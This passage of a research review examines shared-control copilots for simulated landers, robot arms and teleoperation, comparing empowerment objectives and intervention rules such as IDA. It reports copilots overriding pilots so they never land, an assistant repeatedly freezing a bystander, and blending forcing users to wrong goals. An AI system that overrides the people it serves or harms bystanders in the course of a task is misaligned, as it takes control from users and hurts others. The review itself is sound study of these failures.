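The noisy pilot landed less often with the ordinary copilot than alone. This is the only result in the table that points to harm, and it is weak evidence because the gap is only three points and Du and colleagues give averages over ten training runs without saying how much the runs varied. The drop could also have happened because the copilot flew badly, not because it misjudged the landing site.

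With the bonus, every handicapped pilot did better than it did alone. The unimpaired expert landed 58.2 percent of the time without help, but Du and colleagues don't report how often it landed with help, so the simulation can't show whether the bonus harms a pilot who is already good. They then tested both copilots with 20 people.

### Learning empowerment from experience

Simulating random futures works poorly when a situation has many moving parts, because a few random futures cover very little of what could happen. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the simulations with a quantity that the copilot learns from experience. They also changed what it measures. Ordinary empowerment concerns the influence a person could have by choosing actions in the most informative way. Effective empowerment concerns the influence of the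 actions the person actually takes:

effective empowerment = expected sum over time t of γ^t × I(person's action at t; later state | state at t)

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to moments further in the future. The later state is a random number of steps ahead, and that number is typically larger when γ is closer to 1.

To estimate this, Myers and colleagues use contrastive learning, which trains neural networks to pick out matching pairs from mismatched ones. The networks see a moment in the task and have to identify which of many later states really followed it. One network sees the person's current action and another does not. After training, the difference between their scores is, up to a constant,

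log [P(later state | current state, person's action) ÷ P(later state | current state)]

If a later state has a probability of 40 percent after the person's action and 10 percent on average over the person's possible actions, the ratio is 4, and the score is its base-2 logarithm, 2 bits. The copilot receives this score as its reward, so it learns to create situations in which the person's choices strongly affect what happens next.

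Myers and colleagues first made the grid of trapped people harder, with up to ten blocks. With two blocks, their method learned more slowly than the older empowerment method, which is based on random futures, but ended up performing about as well. With more blocks, their method did clearly better, and the older one did worse than a copilot that acted at random. Two methods that inferred what the person wanted, one of which had a model of how the world works, also failed on all but the easiest version.

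The second test was Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A program trained to imitate human play took the person's part. These are the average scores in three kitchens:

| Kitchen | Contrastive empowerment | Inferred reward | Random futures | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
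| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In Cramped Room, the copilot that inferred a reward scored well below one that acted at random. This can't show whether a wrong inference is worse than no help, because a copilot acting at random may still pass an ingredient or stand in the doorway, and Myers and colleagues didn't report how the simulated person did alone. The older empowerment method scored worst of all without inferring the person's aims, so wrong guesses can't explain every low score in that kitchen. The results suggest that the new method is a better copilot than its rivals for these simulated partners. Myers and colleagues did not test it with people, but *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) later applied the idea to coding assistants.

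### Options nobody wants

People sometimes want to give up options, and a copilot that maximises empowerment will work against them. In Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. As c rose, the copilot did more to keep the craft stable. When c was too high, it overrode the pilot and hovered, never landing. Landing lowers empowerment because the craft can no longer move to other places. Salge and colleagues had warned in 2013 that a program maximising empowerment will not head for a goal state with low empowerment. A copilot that always hovers is worse than none for any pilot who can sometimes land alone, even though it makes no guess about the pilot's goal.

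Myers and colleagues give the example of a family with a child, which has fewer places it can go on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that empowerment can also reward the wrong kind of control. Suppose a person has four possible goals and three time steps. One copilot blocks the way to every goal and gives the person seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which makes eight choices per step and 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. Another copilot disables the switches and opens the way to all four goals. The person can reach one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories, or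 3.7 bits. A copilot that maximises empowerment therefore provides the useless switches and blocks the goals.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole histories, whereas Du and colleagues count end states. Counting end states still favors the useless switches, because three steps can leave them in 64 different positions (6 bits), compared with five end states for the useful copilot (2.3 bits). Useless switches aren't the only cause of the problem. In 1,000 randomly generated worlds without such switches, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked situations by empowerment and by a measure of how attainable the goals were. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

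Empowerment does guarantee some benefit under certain conditions. Myers and colleagues proved that effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the average reward of the person being helped, if the copilot looks far enough ahead and the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for an agent acting alone in a world with finitely many states. High empowerment guarantees that the agent can adapt to some extent to a task it learns about later, if no state is more likely to matter than any other.

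Ji and colleagues also show that without that proviso, when some states matter more than others, empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is close to zero. The same can happen when positions vary continuously, because empowerment counts ever finer differences that don't affect the outcome. Both conditions are usual in shared control. A user steering a robot arm across a table wants to reach one of the cups, and rarely a particular point in the air between them. A copilot that ignores which positions matter to the user can't guess the wrong cup, but it may work to preserve movements the user will never make.

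A compromise is to list the possible goals without guessing which one the person has. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure that estimates how likely the person would be to attain each listed goal if they tried, then combines the estimates. A copilot using this measure would have rejected the useless switches. The measure still needs a list of goals, though, so a missing goal is again a problem. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops a similar objective from possible goals. It criticizes empowerment for ignoring the limits of people's ability to find and carry out good actions, and for offering no way to weigh one person's power against another's.

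### The bystander

A copilot that widens one person's options may narrow someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and boxes. They trained the assistant by rewarding it only for helping the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which this happened, out of 100 for each set of abilities.

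| What the assistant can do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

The differences between the two kinds of training are statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues call the second kind "goal inference", but they state in their appendix that this assistant can see the user's goal. The bystander's loss therefore didn't require the assistant to misjudge that goal. When the goal-directed assistant could freeze the bystander, it repeatedly did so while the user was near. Yang and colleagues suggest that the empowerment assistant had less reason to do this, because its calculation of the user's options assumed that the bystander moved at random.

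In one layout, an assistant trained to increase the user's empowerment could push boxes but not pull them, and it ended up blocking the bystander's goal by staying on it for the rest of the episode. The assistant trained on the user's goal didn't do this.

The random assistant is an awkward baseline for judging harm. It may free a trapped bystander by accident, so a trained assistant that leaves the bystander trapped counts as disempowering, even though the bystander would be just as stuck with no assistant. In the last row, the random assistant can also freeze people, which presumably lowers the baseline and makes both trained assistants look better. The percentages show how often the bystander had less influence than under random behaviour, not how often the bystander would have been better off with the assistant switched off.

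Yang and colleagues then rewarded an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of these layouts and did not change significantly in the others, but the user reached fewer goals.

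## Simulations that compare constant help with selective intervention

A copilot can limit the harm from a wrong guess by changing the pilot's command only when it has a good enough reason. Designers disagree about when to intervene, and in one set of simulations the intervention rule determined whether an expert pilot kept its full performance or lost all of it.

### The closest acceptable command

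The copilot of Reddy and colleagues discards every command it considers too poor, then executes whichever of the rest is most like the pilot's. A command survives if

its Q-value − worst Q-value ≥ (1 − tolerance) × (best Q-value − worst Q-value)

The tolerance ranges from 0 to 1. The copilot has full control at 0, because only the command with the best estimated Q-value is allowed, while the pilot flies alone at 1, where every command is allowed. In Lunar Lander, two commands are similar if they have the same steering or main-engine setting, and most similar if they have both in common.

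Suppose the best available command has a Q-value of 10 and the worst −10. With a tolerance of 0.5, a command needs a Q-value of at least 0. The pilot steers left with the main engine off, but that command's Q-value is −4, which is too low. Only the three commands that fire the main engine qualify. The copilot fires the engine but keeps steering left, even if firing it without steering has a higher Q-value.

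A neural network estimates this copilot's Q-values from the craft's state and the pilot's command, after training with a large reward for landing at the right site. Any guess about the site is implicit in the Q-values. If the network associates a push to the left with the wrong site, the command the pilot needs may fail the test. Reddy and colleagues found that explicit Bayesian goal inference worked better for the laggy pilot, but that method requires a list of the sites and a roughly correct model of the pilot.

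### A budget or a price for overriding

Tan and colleagues limit the number of interventions directly. In their budget method, the copilot may override the pilot a fixed number of times per round, after which the pilot's commands always stand. In their penalty method, each override subtracts a set amount from the copilot's reward during training. If the penalty is 2, an override is worthwhile only when it is expected to add more than 2 to the total reward.

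In one simulation, a person walks across a small grid toward a target, past cells of water, and loses 10 points for stepping into the water. When the penalty for intervening is high, the copilot intervenes only if the person is about to enter the water. As the penalty falls, it also corrects inefficient steps toward the target.

A good penalty is hard to choose, so a third version adjusts it automatically to meet a target override rate. If the target is one override in ten steps, each override raises the penalty by 0.9 units and each step without one lowers it by 0.1, so the penalty settles when the copilot hits the target. The copilots overrode often even when the target was low, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this version doesn't suit someone who wants very few interventions.

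All three methods limit how often the copilot overrides the pilot, but they don't check whether an override suits the pilot's goal. At 50 steps a second, a copilot allowed 50 overrides could steer toward the wrong site for a full second.

### Noise and demonstrations

Yoneda and colleagues built their copilot from a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from data. During training, the network receives demonstrators' commands with random noise added and learns to recover the originals, given the state of the craft. In use, the copilot adds noise to the pilot's command:

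noisy command = √s × pilot's command + √(1 − s) × random noise

The copilot then removes the noise in small steps, each moving the command toward those that demonstrators gave in the same state. If s is 0.64, for example, the noisy command is 0.8 times the pilot's command plus 0.6 times the noise, so it keeps much of the pilot's intention, and the denoising corrects the rest.

The diffusion ratio sets how far this process goes. At 0, the pilot's command is unchanged. At 1, s is close to 0, so the noise wipes out the command and the copilot substitutes one that some demonstrator might have given. In a simple test with a left and a right target, a pilot who always wanted the left one usually reached it at moderate ratios. At ratios near 1, the movements were smooth but split evenly between the targets.

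The copilot doesn't keep a running estimate of the goal, so it can't build up the runaway confidence that affects Bayesian copilots. It can still pull the pilot toward the wrong goal, because many of its demonstrations lead there. It also needs demonstrations of what the pilot wants to do, which amounts to needing a complete goal set.

### Agreement across every goal

McMahan and colleagues keep the diffusion copilot but let it act only under a strict condition. They call the result Interventional Diffusion Assistance, or IDA. They first train an expert program that can see the goal. Its demonstrations, with the goal removed, train the copilot, and its Q-values provide a way to compare the copilot's command with the pilot's. At every step, IDA makes this comparison for each possible goal and calculates

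score = (goals for which the copilot's command is better − goals for which it is worse) ÷ all goals

The copilot's command replaces the pilot's only if the score is exactly 1.

In Lunar Lander with nine landing sites, for example, the pilot might steer hard to the right while the copilot proposes levelling the craft. Levelling is better for eight of the sites, but steering right is better for the ninth, at the far right. The score is (8 − 1)/9, or 7/9, so the pilot's command stands. A moment later the craft is about to tip over, and levelling is better for all nine sites. The score is now 1, so the copilot intervenes. IDA makes a new comparison at the next step.

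At the first step, IDA failed to correct a mistake if the pilot wanted one of the first eight sites, but avoided making one if the pilot wanted the ninth. The rule ignores how likely each site is, so a single site can block an intervention even when the pilot's earlier commands have nearly ruled it out. McMahan and colleagues suggest dropping unlikely goals from the comparison in future versions, which would allow more help but bring back the risk of ruling out the true goal.

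McMahan and colleagues object to Tan and colleagues' penalty because it discourages useful interventions along with unnecessary ones. The penalty method also requires training with a particular pilot, while IDA's rule depends only on how good the commands are.

### The same copilot under two rules

McMahan and colleagues tested IDA in Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm. The pilot applies a turning force to each joint to bring the fingertip to a target that can appear anywhere within reach. Only the pilot knows where the target is. The table shows targets hit per minute.

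| Copilot | Expert | Noisy pilot | Laggy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| Diffusion copilot, always active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IDA | 18.8 | 3.3 | 8.7 |

The copilot that modified every command caused the clearest harm in any of these simulations. An expert who hit a target about every three seconds alone hit none with its help, and the noisy and laggy pilots also dropped to zero. IDA used the same diffusion copilot but let it act only when its action was better than the pilot's for every possible goal. With IDA, the noisy pilot hit about twice as many targets as it did alone.

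The differences were smaller in Lunar Lander. McMahan and colleagues also tried a simpler neural network as the copilot, which allowed a comparison with Tan and colleagues' penalty. The table shows the percentage of successful landings.

| Copilot | Expert | Noisy pilot | Laggy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 21 | 61 |
| Diffusion copilot, always active | 93.3 | 75 | 92 |
| IDA | 100 | 83 | 100 |
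| Simpler network, always active | 92 | 54 | 85 |
| Simpler network with a penalty | 100 | 58 | 76 |
| Simpler network with IDA's rule | 99 | 83 | 96 |

Only the expert did worse with help than without it, mostly with the two copilots that are always active. For the noisy and laggy pilots, the constantly active diffusion copilot was worse than IDA but far better than no help. The penalty prevented the expert's losses as well as IDA did, but it helped the handicapped pilots less.

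The noisy and laggy pilots switch between expert and faulty control, so McMahan and colleagues could check when IDA intervened. It intervened more often during periods of faulty control. In one example, the pilot tried to fire the main engine while the craft was tilting, which would have flipped it, but the copilot fired a side engine instead.

### A wrong goal or poor control?

These results show that constant help can harm a good pilot, but they don't establish that a wrong guess about the pilot's goal caused the harm. McMahan and colleagues suggest that in Reacher the copilot may have been unable to work out the exact target from the pilot's commands. It might equally have been unable to move precisely. *FlashBack* (2025) gives some support to the second explanation. It reports that a diffusion copilot like Yoneda and colleagues' never succeeded at inserting a charger plug, a high-precision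 task, under any of ten noise settings.

The diffusion ratio may also have been wrong for the task. McMahan and colleagues used 0.2, which they describe as the best setting found by Yoneda and colleagues. But Yoneda and colleagues chose 0.2 for pushing a block and 0.4 for Lunar Lander, and didn't test Reacher. Testing a copilot that was told the target would have helped separate these explanations, since it could fail only through poor control.

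Yoneda and colleagues' block-pushing task offers better evidence about wrong goals. A simulated robot arm pushes a block toward one of two zones, and each attempt ends in the correct zone, in the wrong zone or when time runs out. They report the percentages of attempts that ended in the correct zone and that ran out of time, so the remainder ended in the wrong zone.

| Pilot | Copilot | Correct zone | Wrong zone | Out of time |
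|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | None | 62.3 | 0.3 | 37.3 |
| Noisy | Diffusion | 75.7 | 4.3 | 20.0 |
| Laggy | None | 42.0 | 0 | 58.0 |
| Laggy | Diffusion | 74.3 | 4.3 | 21.3 |
| Expert | None | 99.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Expert | Diffusion | 94.7 | 0 | 5.3 |

The noisy and laggy pilots almost never pushed the block into the wrong zone alone, but did so about once in 23 attempts with the copilot. They still benefited overall because far fewer attempts ran out of time. The expert did worse with the copilot, but all of its extra failures were timeouts, and it never pushed the block into the wrong zone. The copilot may have slowed the expert down by pulling the arm toward the wrong zone, or it may have pushed the block badly.

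At a diffusion ratio of 1, where the copilot ignores the pilot, the expert's success fell to 51 percent, and 43 percent of attempts ended in the wrong zone. In Lunar Lander, the same setting cut the expert's success from 77.7 to 29.3 percent, while its crash rate rose only from 12.3 to 15.3 percent. The copilot flew safely but usually failed to land where the pilot wanted. At the recommended ratio of 0.4, the expert succeeded 78.7 percent of the time, no worse than alone. Unlike McMahan and colleagues' flawless expert, this one had room to improve, so better flying could have made up for some wrong guesses.

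A copilot can also do severe harm without guessing the goal. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, Schaff and Walter (2020) trained copilots to make the smallest corrections needed to meet general requirements such as not crashing. In one simulated task, the pilot had to fly a drone to a floating target. A copilot trained with a laggy pilot cut a noisy pilot's crash rate from 21.2 to 7.5 percent, but also cut its success rate from 77.2 to 0.8 percent. It stabilised the drone so strongly that the pilot could hardly go anywhere. It even cut the laggy pilot's success rate, from 67.6 to 6 percent.

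Results with Reddy and colleagues' rule are mixed. In their tests, the copilot raised a noisy pilot's success rate from 15 to 24 percent. Du and colleagues tested a copilot trained on the same principle, and their noisy pilot's success rate fell slightly, from 11.6 to 8.5 percent.

Reddy and colleagues found a bigger drop when they tested mismatched pairs. The noisy pilot landed 15 percent of the time alone, but only 4 percent of the time with a copilot that had trained with a pilot who never gave a command. This copilot had no chance to learn how commands relate to landing sites, so it could easily have misread them. But the laggy pilot's success rate rose to 29 percent with the same copilot, which is hard to explain if misreading was the main problem.

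### How far IDA's guarantee reaches

McMahan and colleagues prove a theorem about IDA's expected return, the total reward with later rewards discounted. For a near-optimal pilot, the return with IDA is at least as high as the pilot's return alone. For a very poor pilot, it is at least as high as the return of the constantly active copilot. They write in their conclusion that the method "does not degrade human performance", but the theorem doesn't establish this for the many pilots who are neither near-optimal nor very poor.

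The proof begins with single steps. Whenever IDA replaces a command, the new command has a higher Q-value for every goal, so it must be better for the pilot's true goal too. But the replacement takes the craft to states that the pilot alone might never have reached, and the pilot may perform worse there. The proof therefore subtracts an allowance:

return with IDA ≥ pilot's return − β × R × (γ ÷ (1 − γ))² × D

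Here β is roughly the share of control that IDA takes from the pilot, R is the range of the reward at each step, γ is the discount factor, and D measures how much the pilot's and copilot's choices differ.

If γ is 0.99, a common value, the squared term is 9,801. With R at 1, no two returns can differ by more than 100. If D is 0.5 and IDA takes 5 percent of control (β = 0.05), the allowance is 245, so the bound holds for any result, including complete failure. It becomes informative only when β is below about 2 percent. For a near-optimal pilot, β and the allowance are close to zero because the copilot can't improve on the pilot's commands for the true goal, so the guarantee for experts is only that IDA will rarely intervene.

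The guarantee for very poor pilots has a gap because its proof assumes that when IDA doesn't intervene, the pilot's command is at least as good as the copilot's for every goal. In the example with a score of 7/9, IDA didn't intervene even though the copilot's command was better for eight of the nine sites. If a pilot wants the site at the far left but keeps steering right, each command is terrible for that goal but may be the best one for the site at the far right, in which case IDA doesn't intervene. The constantly active copilot might land this pilot more often, which would contradict the theorem.

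IDA also values each command as if the expert would take over afterwards. Suppose the copilot proposes a fast, steep approach. The expert would land from it 95 percent of the time, but this pilot only 30 percent. After the pilot's own, gentler command, the expert would land 90 percent of the time and the pilot 60 percent. If the same holds for every landing site, IDA chooses the steep approach and halves the pilot's chance of landing, unless further interventions rescue the flight. Expert pilots don't have this problem, because for them the assumption is correct.

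The guarantee also holds only if the true goal is among those compared. If the pilot wants to abandon the landing and fly upward, that command may be judged worse than the copilot's for all nine sites. The score would then be 1, the maximum, and IDA would override the pilot. Omitting a landing site that lies between two listed ones is probably less of a problem, since a good command for that site will often be good for one of its neighbours.

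Finally, the Q-values have to be accurate. McMahan and colleagues found that Q-values were poor in unfamiliar states unless the expert had trained from many random starting positions. They also tested IDA in Reacher with less suitable information. In one version, IDA didn't know where targets could appear and used possible next positions of the arm as substitute goals, and the expert's rate fell from 18.8 to 18.0 targets a minute. In another, the Q-values came from training with only five target positions, and the rate was 18.5. When targets appeared in only one quarter of the arm's range, the second version lowered the expert's rate from 19.05 to 17.9.

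These losses are small and may be due to chance. With targets along a line, ordinary IDA raised the expert's rate from 17.7 to 20.0 targets a minute, although a truly optimal expert could not have improved. Differences of one or two targets a minute may therefore mean little. None of these losses came close to the collapse with the constantly active copilot.

The evidence that IDA helps pilots of middling skill comes from experiments. The laggy pilot landed 61 percent of the time alone, which puts it in this middle range, and 100 percent of the time with IDA. Eight human beginners also landed far more often with IDA than without help. IDA has since become a standard point of comparison, and Farhadi and colleagues used it as one of the baselines for their own system in 2026.

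### What the cited papers measured

McMahan and colleagues write that earlier systems may degrade a pilot's performance, particularly when the copilot infers the wrong goal. They cite Tan and colleagues and Du and colleagues, but neither paper measured this effect.

Tan and colleagues plotted total reward against intervention rate and found that most simulated pilots did much better with help. Their copilots don't infer goals explicitly, and the researchers leave whether goal inference is necessary to future work. They also tested the game *Super Mario Bros.*, where every pilot has the same goal of reaching the flag at the end of the level. They don't report separate results for flights in which the copilot misjudged the goal.

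Du and colleagues report copilots inferring the wrong goal and performance falling below the unassisted baseline, but in separate experiments. The grid experiment had no condition without a copilot, and in Lunar Lander they didn't measure whether the copilot had inferred the wrong landing site.

### Pilots who never react

The simulated pilots in these studies have similar names but very different abilities. The table compares the pilots' percentage of successful Lunar Lander landings when flying alone and with each team's constantly active copilot, without an empowerment bonus.

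| Study | Expert alone → assisted | Noisy alone → assisted | Laggy alone → assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | 72 → not tested | 15 → 24 | 15 → 28.7 |
| Du and colleagues | 58.2 → not reported | 11.6 → 8.5 | 11.9 → 38.4 |
| Yoneda and colleagues | 77.7 → 78.7 | 20.7 → 68.0 | 21.3 → 75.0 |
| McMahan and colleagues | 100 → 93.3 | 21 → 75 | 61 → 92 |

All four laggy pilots have a nominal lag rate of 85 percent, but their success rates without assistance range from 11.9 to 61 percent. The games and the underlying experts also differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the copilots. Two of the four studies report no assisted result for the expert, the pilot most likely to do worse with help.

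A noisy or laggy simulated pilot is an expert with random faults. Between faults it steers correctly, so the copilot gets clearer evidence of its goal than a confused beginner would provide. Its faults also don't depend on the copilot, so it never fights an unwanted correction, gives up, or learns to exaggerate a command to get a response. Simulations with such pilots can measure how a copilot affects a fixed pattern of commands, but not how a person would change that pattern after the copilot guesses wrong. People might compensate and reduce the harm, or overcorrect and make it worse.

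*Proximal State Nudging* (2026) uses simulated students that improve with experience in Lunar Lander, and measures how well they fly afterwards without help. The students learned more with the paper's new teaching method than with Reddy and colleagues' copilot, blending or no assistance. A simulation with a fixed pilot could not show this effect, because the pilot's unassisted skill never changes.

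Researchers can also vary the pilots more widely. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) pairs each copilot with several kinds of simulated pilot, including kinds it didn't train with, and reports that a copilot adding corrections to the pilot's commands performed well with all of them. Schaff and Walter, whose copilots also add corrections, had less consistent results and concluded that laggy and noisy pilots don't capture how people behave.

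They therefore trained programs to imitate the commands of nine real players of Lunar Lander. Flying alone, these imitators landed successfully 0.3 percent of the time. A copilot trained with them cut their crashes from 99.6 to 1.5 percent by keeping the craft in the air, but their success rate stayed at 0.3 percent. When 16 people flew with the same copilot, however, they landed successfully about 90 percent of the time after some practice.

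## Experiments in which people were helped toward the wrong goal

Unlike most simulated pilots, people can fight a copilot, work around it or give in to it. A few experiments have studied these reactions by deliberately making the copilot misjudge the person's goal. When the experimenter controls whether the copilot's guess is right and keeps the person, machine and task the same, a difference in performance is good evidence that the wrong guess caused it. However, several of these experiments did not also test people without assistance.

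### Timid and aggressive help

Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students make a robot grasp an object on a table by moving their own arms, whose pose was tracked and used as the command. The table held two objects, and the student's goal was always the farther one. In half the trials, the experimenters gave the copilot the goal. In the other half, the copilot assumed that the student wanted whichever object was closer to the student's arm pose, so it started with the wrong object and switched only once the arm had moved closer to the right one. Half the tasks were easy, and the other half put the goal at the limit of what the interface could reach.

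Each student did every kind of task with timid help and with aggressive help. In both modes, the copilot's confidence rose as the student's arm approached the predicted object. The timid copilot's share of control rose with its confidence up to a maximum, so the student always kept some control. The aggressive copilot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

A trial took about 28 seconds on average. Trials with a wrong guess took 30.1 seconds longer than trials with a right one, hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and aggressive help took 19.4 seconds longer than timid help. The last figure means little by itself because it averages over right and wrong guesses, and the copilot was wrong in half the trials. Timid help was faster when the guess was wrong. When the guess was right, the two modes took about the same time on easy tasks, but aggressive help was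 faster for every student on hard tasks. The analysis confirmed that the effect of aggressiveness depended on whether the guess was right. It didn't confirm that difficulty changed this pattern (p = 0.11), but eight students may have been too few to show it.

Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive help saves time overall only if the copilot is wrong in less than 16 percent of cases. At that error rate the two modes take equal time, so aggressive help must lose about five times as much time on a wrong guess as it saves on a right one. Given the average difference of 19.4 seconds, that means roughly 48 seconds lost per wrong guess and 9 seconds saved per right one. In a task like this one, timid help would be faster on average even if the copilot guessed right 80 percent of the time.

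The students mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. *Assitive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks*, Dragan and Srinivasa's shorter report on the same experiment, states that all of them favoured aggressive help on hard tasks when the copilot was right, and that they clearly preferred timid help when it was wrong. They were split on easy tasks when the copilot guessed right, as some accepted a slightly slower trial to feel more in control. Students also said that they no longer trusted the aggressive mode after seeing the robot go wrong, and that they couldn't tell from the robot's motion whether it was right. A wrong guess may therefore make later, correct help less valuable.

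The students worked without help only during training, and Dragan and Srinivasa used those trials to adjust for differences in skill, not to compare assisted with unassisted times. Their experiment therefore shows that aggressive help toward the wrong object is much worse than timid help, but not that either is worse than no help. The test was also fairly mild, since a student could always correct the copilot's guess by reaching toward the right object. Students facing aggressive, wrong help quickly did so, and Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a copilot could detect this struggle early and give way.

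A better predictor might have prevented much of the trouble. Dragan and Srinivasa replayed the recorded movements through a method that used the arm's starting position as well as its current one. This method identified the right object for a significantly larger part of each movement. Prediction was also easier under timid help, because students moved less precisely when the robot was in charge. Strong help can weaken the evidence the copilot relies on. The replay can't show how much time the better predictor would have saved, because the students would have moved differently with it.

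### A wrong pull compared with no pull

*Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation*, by van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues, included an unassisted condition, but its copilot was wrong about a position rather than the goal. In a virtual environment, fourteen people inserted a welding tool into a tube 30 millimetres wide, with a clearance of only 0.1 millimetres. The copilot pulled on the control handle with up to 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-kilogram object, to guide the tool along a planned path. People could overrule it by pushing harder, since only the handle's position controlled the tool.

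The researchers sometimes shifted the path up or down by 7.5 or 17.5 millimetres. Participants knew that the guidance might be inaccurate, but they saw the scene only from above, which hid the error. They did the task with two handles, one that conveyed contact forces well and one that conveyed them poorly. The table shows the sum of the average times, in seconds, for the four stages of the task.

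| Guidance | Good sense of touch | Poor sense of touch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 17.7 |
| Accurate | 10.9 | 13.2 |
| 7.5 mm too high | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| 7.5 mm too low | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| 17.5 mm too high | 14.2 | 17.2 |
| 17.5 mm too low | 19.6 | 23.1 |

Most of the inaccurate guidance was worse than accurate guidance but better than none. Only the largest downward error made people slower than they were without guidance, by 24 percent with one handle and 30 percent with the other. The researchers statistically compared inaccurate guidance only with accurate guidance, so the size of this slowdown is uncertain.

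The totals combine a benefit and a harm. Even guidance that was 17.5 millimetres too low helped people bring the tool up to the tube and align it. With the better handle, this took 4.5 seconds instead of 5.8, but pushing the tool in took 10.2 seconds instead of 5.1 because the downward pull jammed it against the tube. With the other handle, insertion took more than three times as long as it did without guidance. Pulling someone the wrong way through open space probably does less harm than doing so where the machine can jam or collide. Van Oosterhout and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in which people did worse with guidance that ignored obstacles than with manual control.

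The researchers had expected a better sense of touch to help people notice and cope with wrong guidance, but found no evidence that it did. A person who feels a force on the handle has to work out whether it comes from the tube or the copilot, and participants seemed to get confused when the tool jammed.

### Goals the copilot doesn't know

Zurek and colleagues tested goals that were missing from the copilot's list. Their 11 participants used a keyboard to steer a simulated robot arm, because the pandemic ruled out tests with a real one. In one task, the goal was on the list. In another, participants had to reach a point the copilot didn't know about, and in a third they had to pour from a cup, where both the skill and the place were new to the copilot. They did each task without help, with ordinary blending and with the researchers' own copilot.

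Blending used the distance rule. Both unfamiliar tasks brought the arm close to a listed goal, so the rule gave the copilot control when the copilot's guess about the goal was wrong.

Zurek and colleagues designed their copilot to return control when no listed goal explains the commands. For each goal, it first works out how wasteful the person's path would be if that were the goal:

extra cost = cost of the path so far + cost of the best way to finish − cost of the best path from the start

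It then calculates a confidence for each goal, and the user's share from the confidence in the most likely one:

confidence = (n × k) ÷ (2 × (λ + extra cost))

w = 1 ÷ confidence, but never more than 1

Here n is the number of time steps so far, k is the number of dimensions in a command, and λ is a positive constant. The confidence estimates β, which measures the pilot's consistency. A high estimate means that the person moved much as someone heading for this goal would.

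Suppose k is 3, λ is 5, and the arm has been moving for 20 steps. If the path has an extra cost of 1 for cup A, the confidence is 60 ÷ 12, or 5, and the person keeps a 0.2 share of control. If the extra cost is 55, the confidence is 0.5 and the person has full control. Because the copilot computes a confidence for each goal separately, it avoids the false certainty in the example with three goals.

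The formula includes the number of steps because even a good pilot makes more small mistakes over time. The constant λ keeps the copilot from becoming very confident after one or two good commands. With the values above, even a perfect pilot keeps full control for the first three steps.

The formula gives the method two weaknesses. Measuring costs in smaller units makes the numbers larger and the confidence lower, so the designer has to choose a scale on which 1 is a sensible boundary. And a person heading for an unlisted goal directly behind cup A will seem to be heading efficiently for A until the arm passes it.

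When the goal was on the list, participants pressed significantly fewer keys and stayed significantly closer to a path they had seen beforehand with the new copilot than alone, and did about as well with it as with blending. On the two unfamiliar tasks, they did significantly better on both measures with the new copilot than with blending (p = 0.0005 for key presses and p = 0.005 for distance from the path).

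There is fairly strong indirect evidence that blending was worse than no help on those tasks, though Zurek and colleagues don't report a direct test. They found their own copilot "essentially indistinguishable" from no help, as expected of a copilot that returns full control, and blending was significantly worse than that copilot. They also mention that blending forced people to an incorrect goal and so prevented them from pouring. The evidence is stronger for effort than for error, because the margin they used to judge their copilot no worse than no help is harder to interpret for error.

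Two of their other measures, smoothness of movement and participants' ratings, would not have revealed the problem. In the pouring task, blending made the movements smoother because it replaced much of the person's uneven input, even though it took the arm to the wrong place. Participants also rated whether the robot understood them, reduced their effort and was useful. On the unfamiliar tasks they gave low scores to blending, to no help and to the new copilot alike, since a question about usefulness can't distinguish a copilot that does nothing from one that gets in the way.

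Returning control to the user prevents harm but doesn't make the unfamiliar task any easier. Participants therefore demonstrated each new task five times, and the copilot learned a cost function from the demonstrations and added it to its list. The copilot then reduced effort on both tasks compared with no help. It also made pouring smoother, but it didn't make the simple reaching task smoother or more accurate.

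Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very noisy operator can look like someone with a new goal. In the example above, the copilot withdraws its help at an extra cost of 55, whether the person is steering steadily toward an unlisted cup or shakily toward cup A. A person with a tremor could therefore lose help even when the copilot has guessed the goal correctly. That person would be no worse off than without a copilot but would miss the help that a better one could give. The study can't show how common this would be, since most of its participants were young people with a technical background.

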